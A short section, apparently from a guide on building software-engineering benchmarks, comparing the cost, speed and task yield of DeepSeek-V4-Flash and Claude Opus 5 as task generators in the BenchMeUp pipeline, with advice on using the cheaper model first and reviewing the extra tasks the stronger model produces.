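### Using a stronger generator

A stronger model can turn more of the same source material into tasks. Bouzenia and Pradel compared two models in BenchMeUp, their pipeline for building software-engineering benchmarks. For three kinds of task, both models started from the same candidates and produced 50 finished tasks of each kind.

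| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost per finished task | $0.18–0.30 | about $10 |
| Construction time per finished task | about 25 minutes | about 9 minutes |

Opus 5 cost about 40 times as much as DeepSeek, but it built tasks from 40 of the 96 candidates that DeepSeek had dropped on these three kinds of task. A builder with plenty of candidates can use the cheaper model and accept the dropped ones, but the stronger model may be worth the price when candidates are scarce, as with TerminalWorld's recordings.

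Trying every candidate with DeepSeek first, and using Opus 5 only for those DeepSeek drops, should cost less than using Opus 5 for everything. If Opus 5 cost about $10 for each of the 96 dropped candidates, the 40 extra tasks would cost about $24 each. That is expensive for generation, but much less than paying two specialists to review a long task.

Bouzenia and Pradel did not compare how many of each model's tasks were valid. DeepSeek may have dropped some of the 40 tasks because it could not build them and others because they did not meet the criteria. If any failed the criteria, Opus 5 enlarged the benchmark with tasks that did not belong in it. A builder can find out by having reviewers check those 40 separately before paying to generate more.
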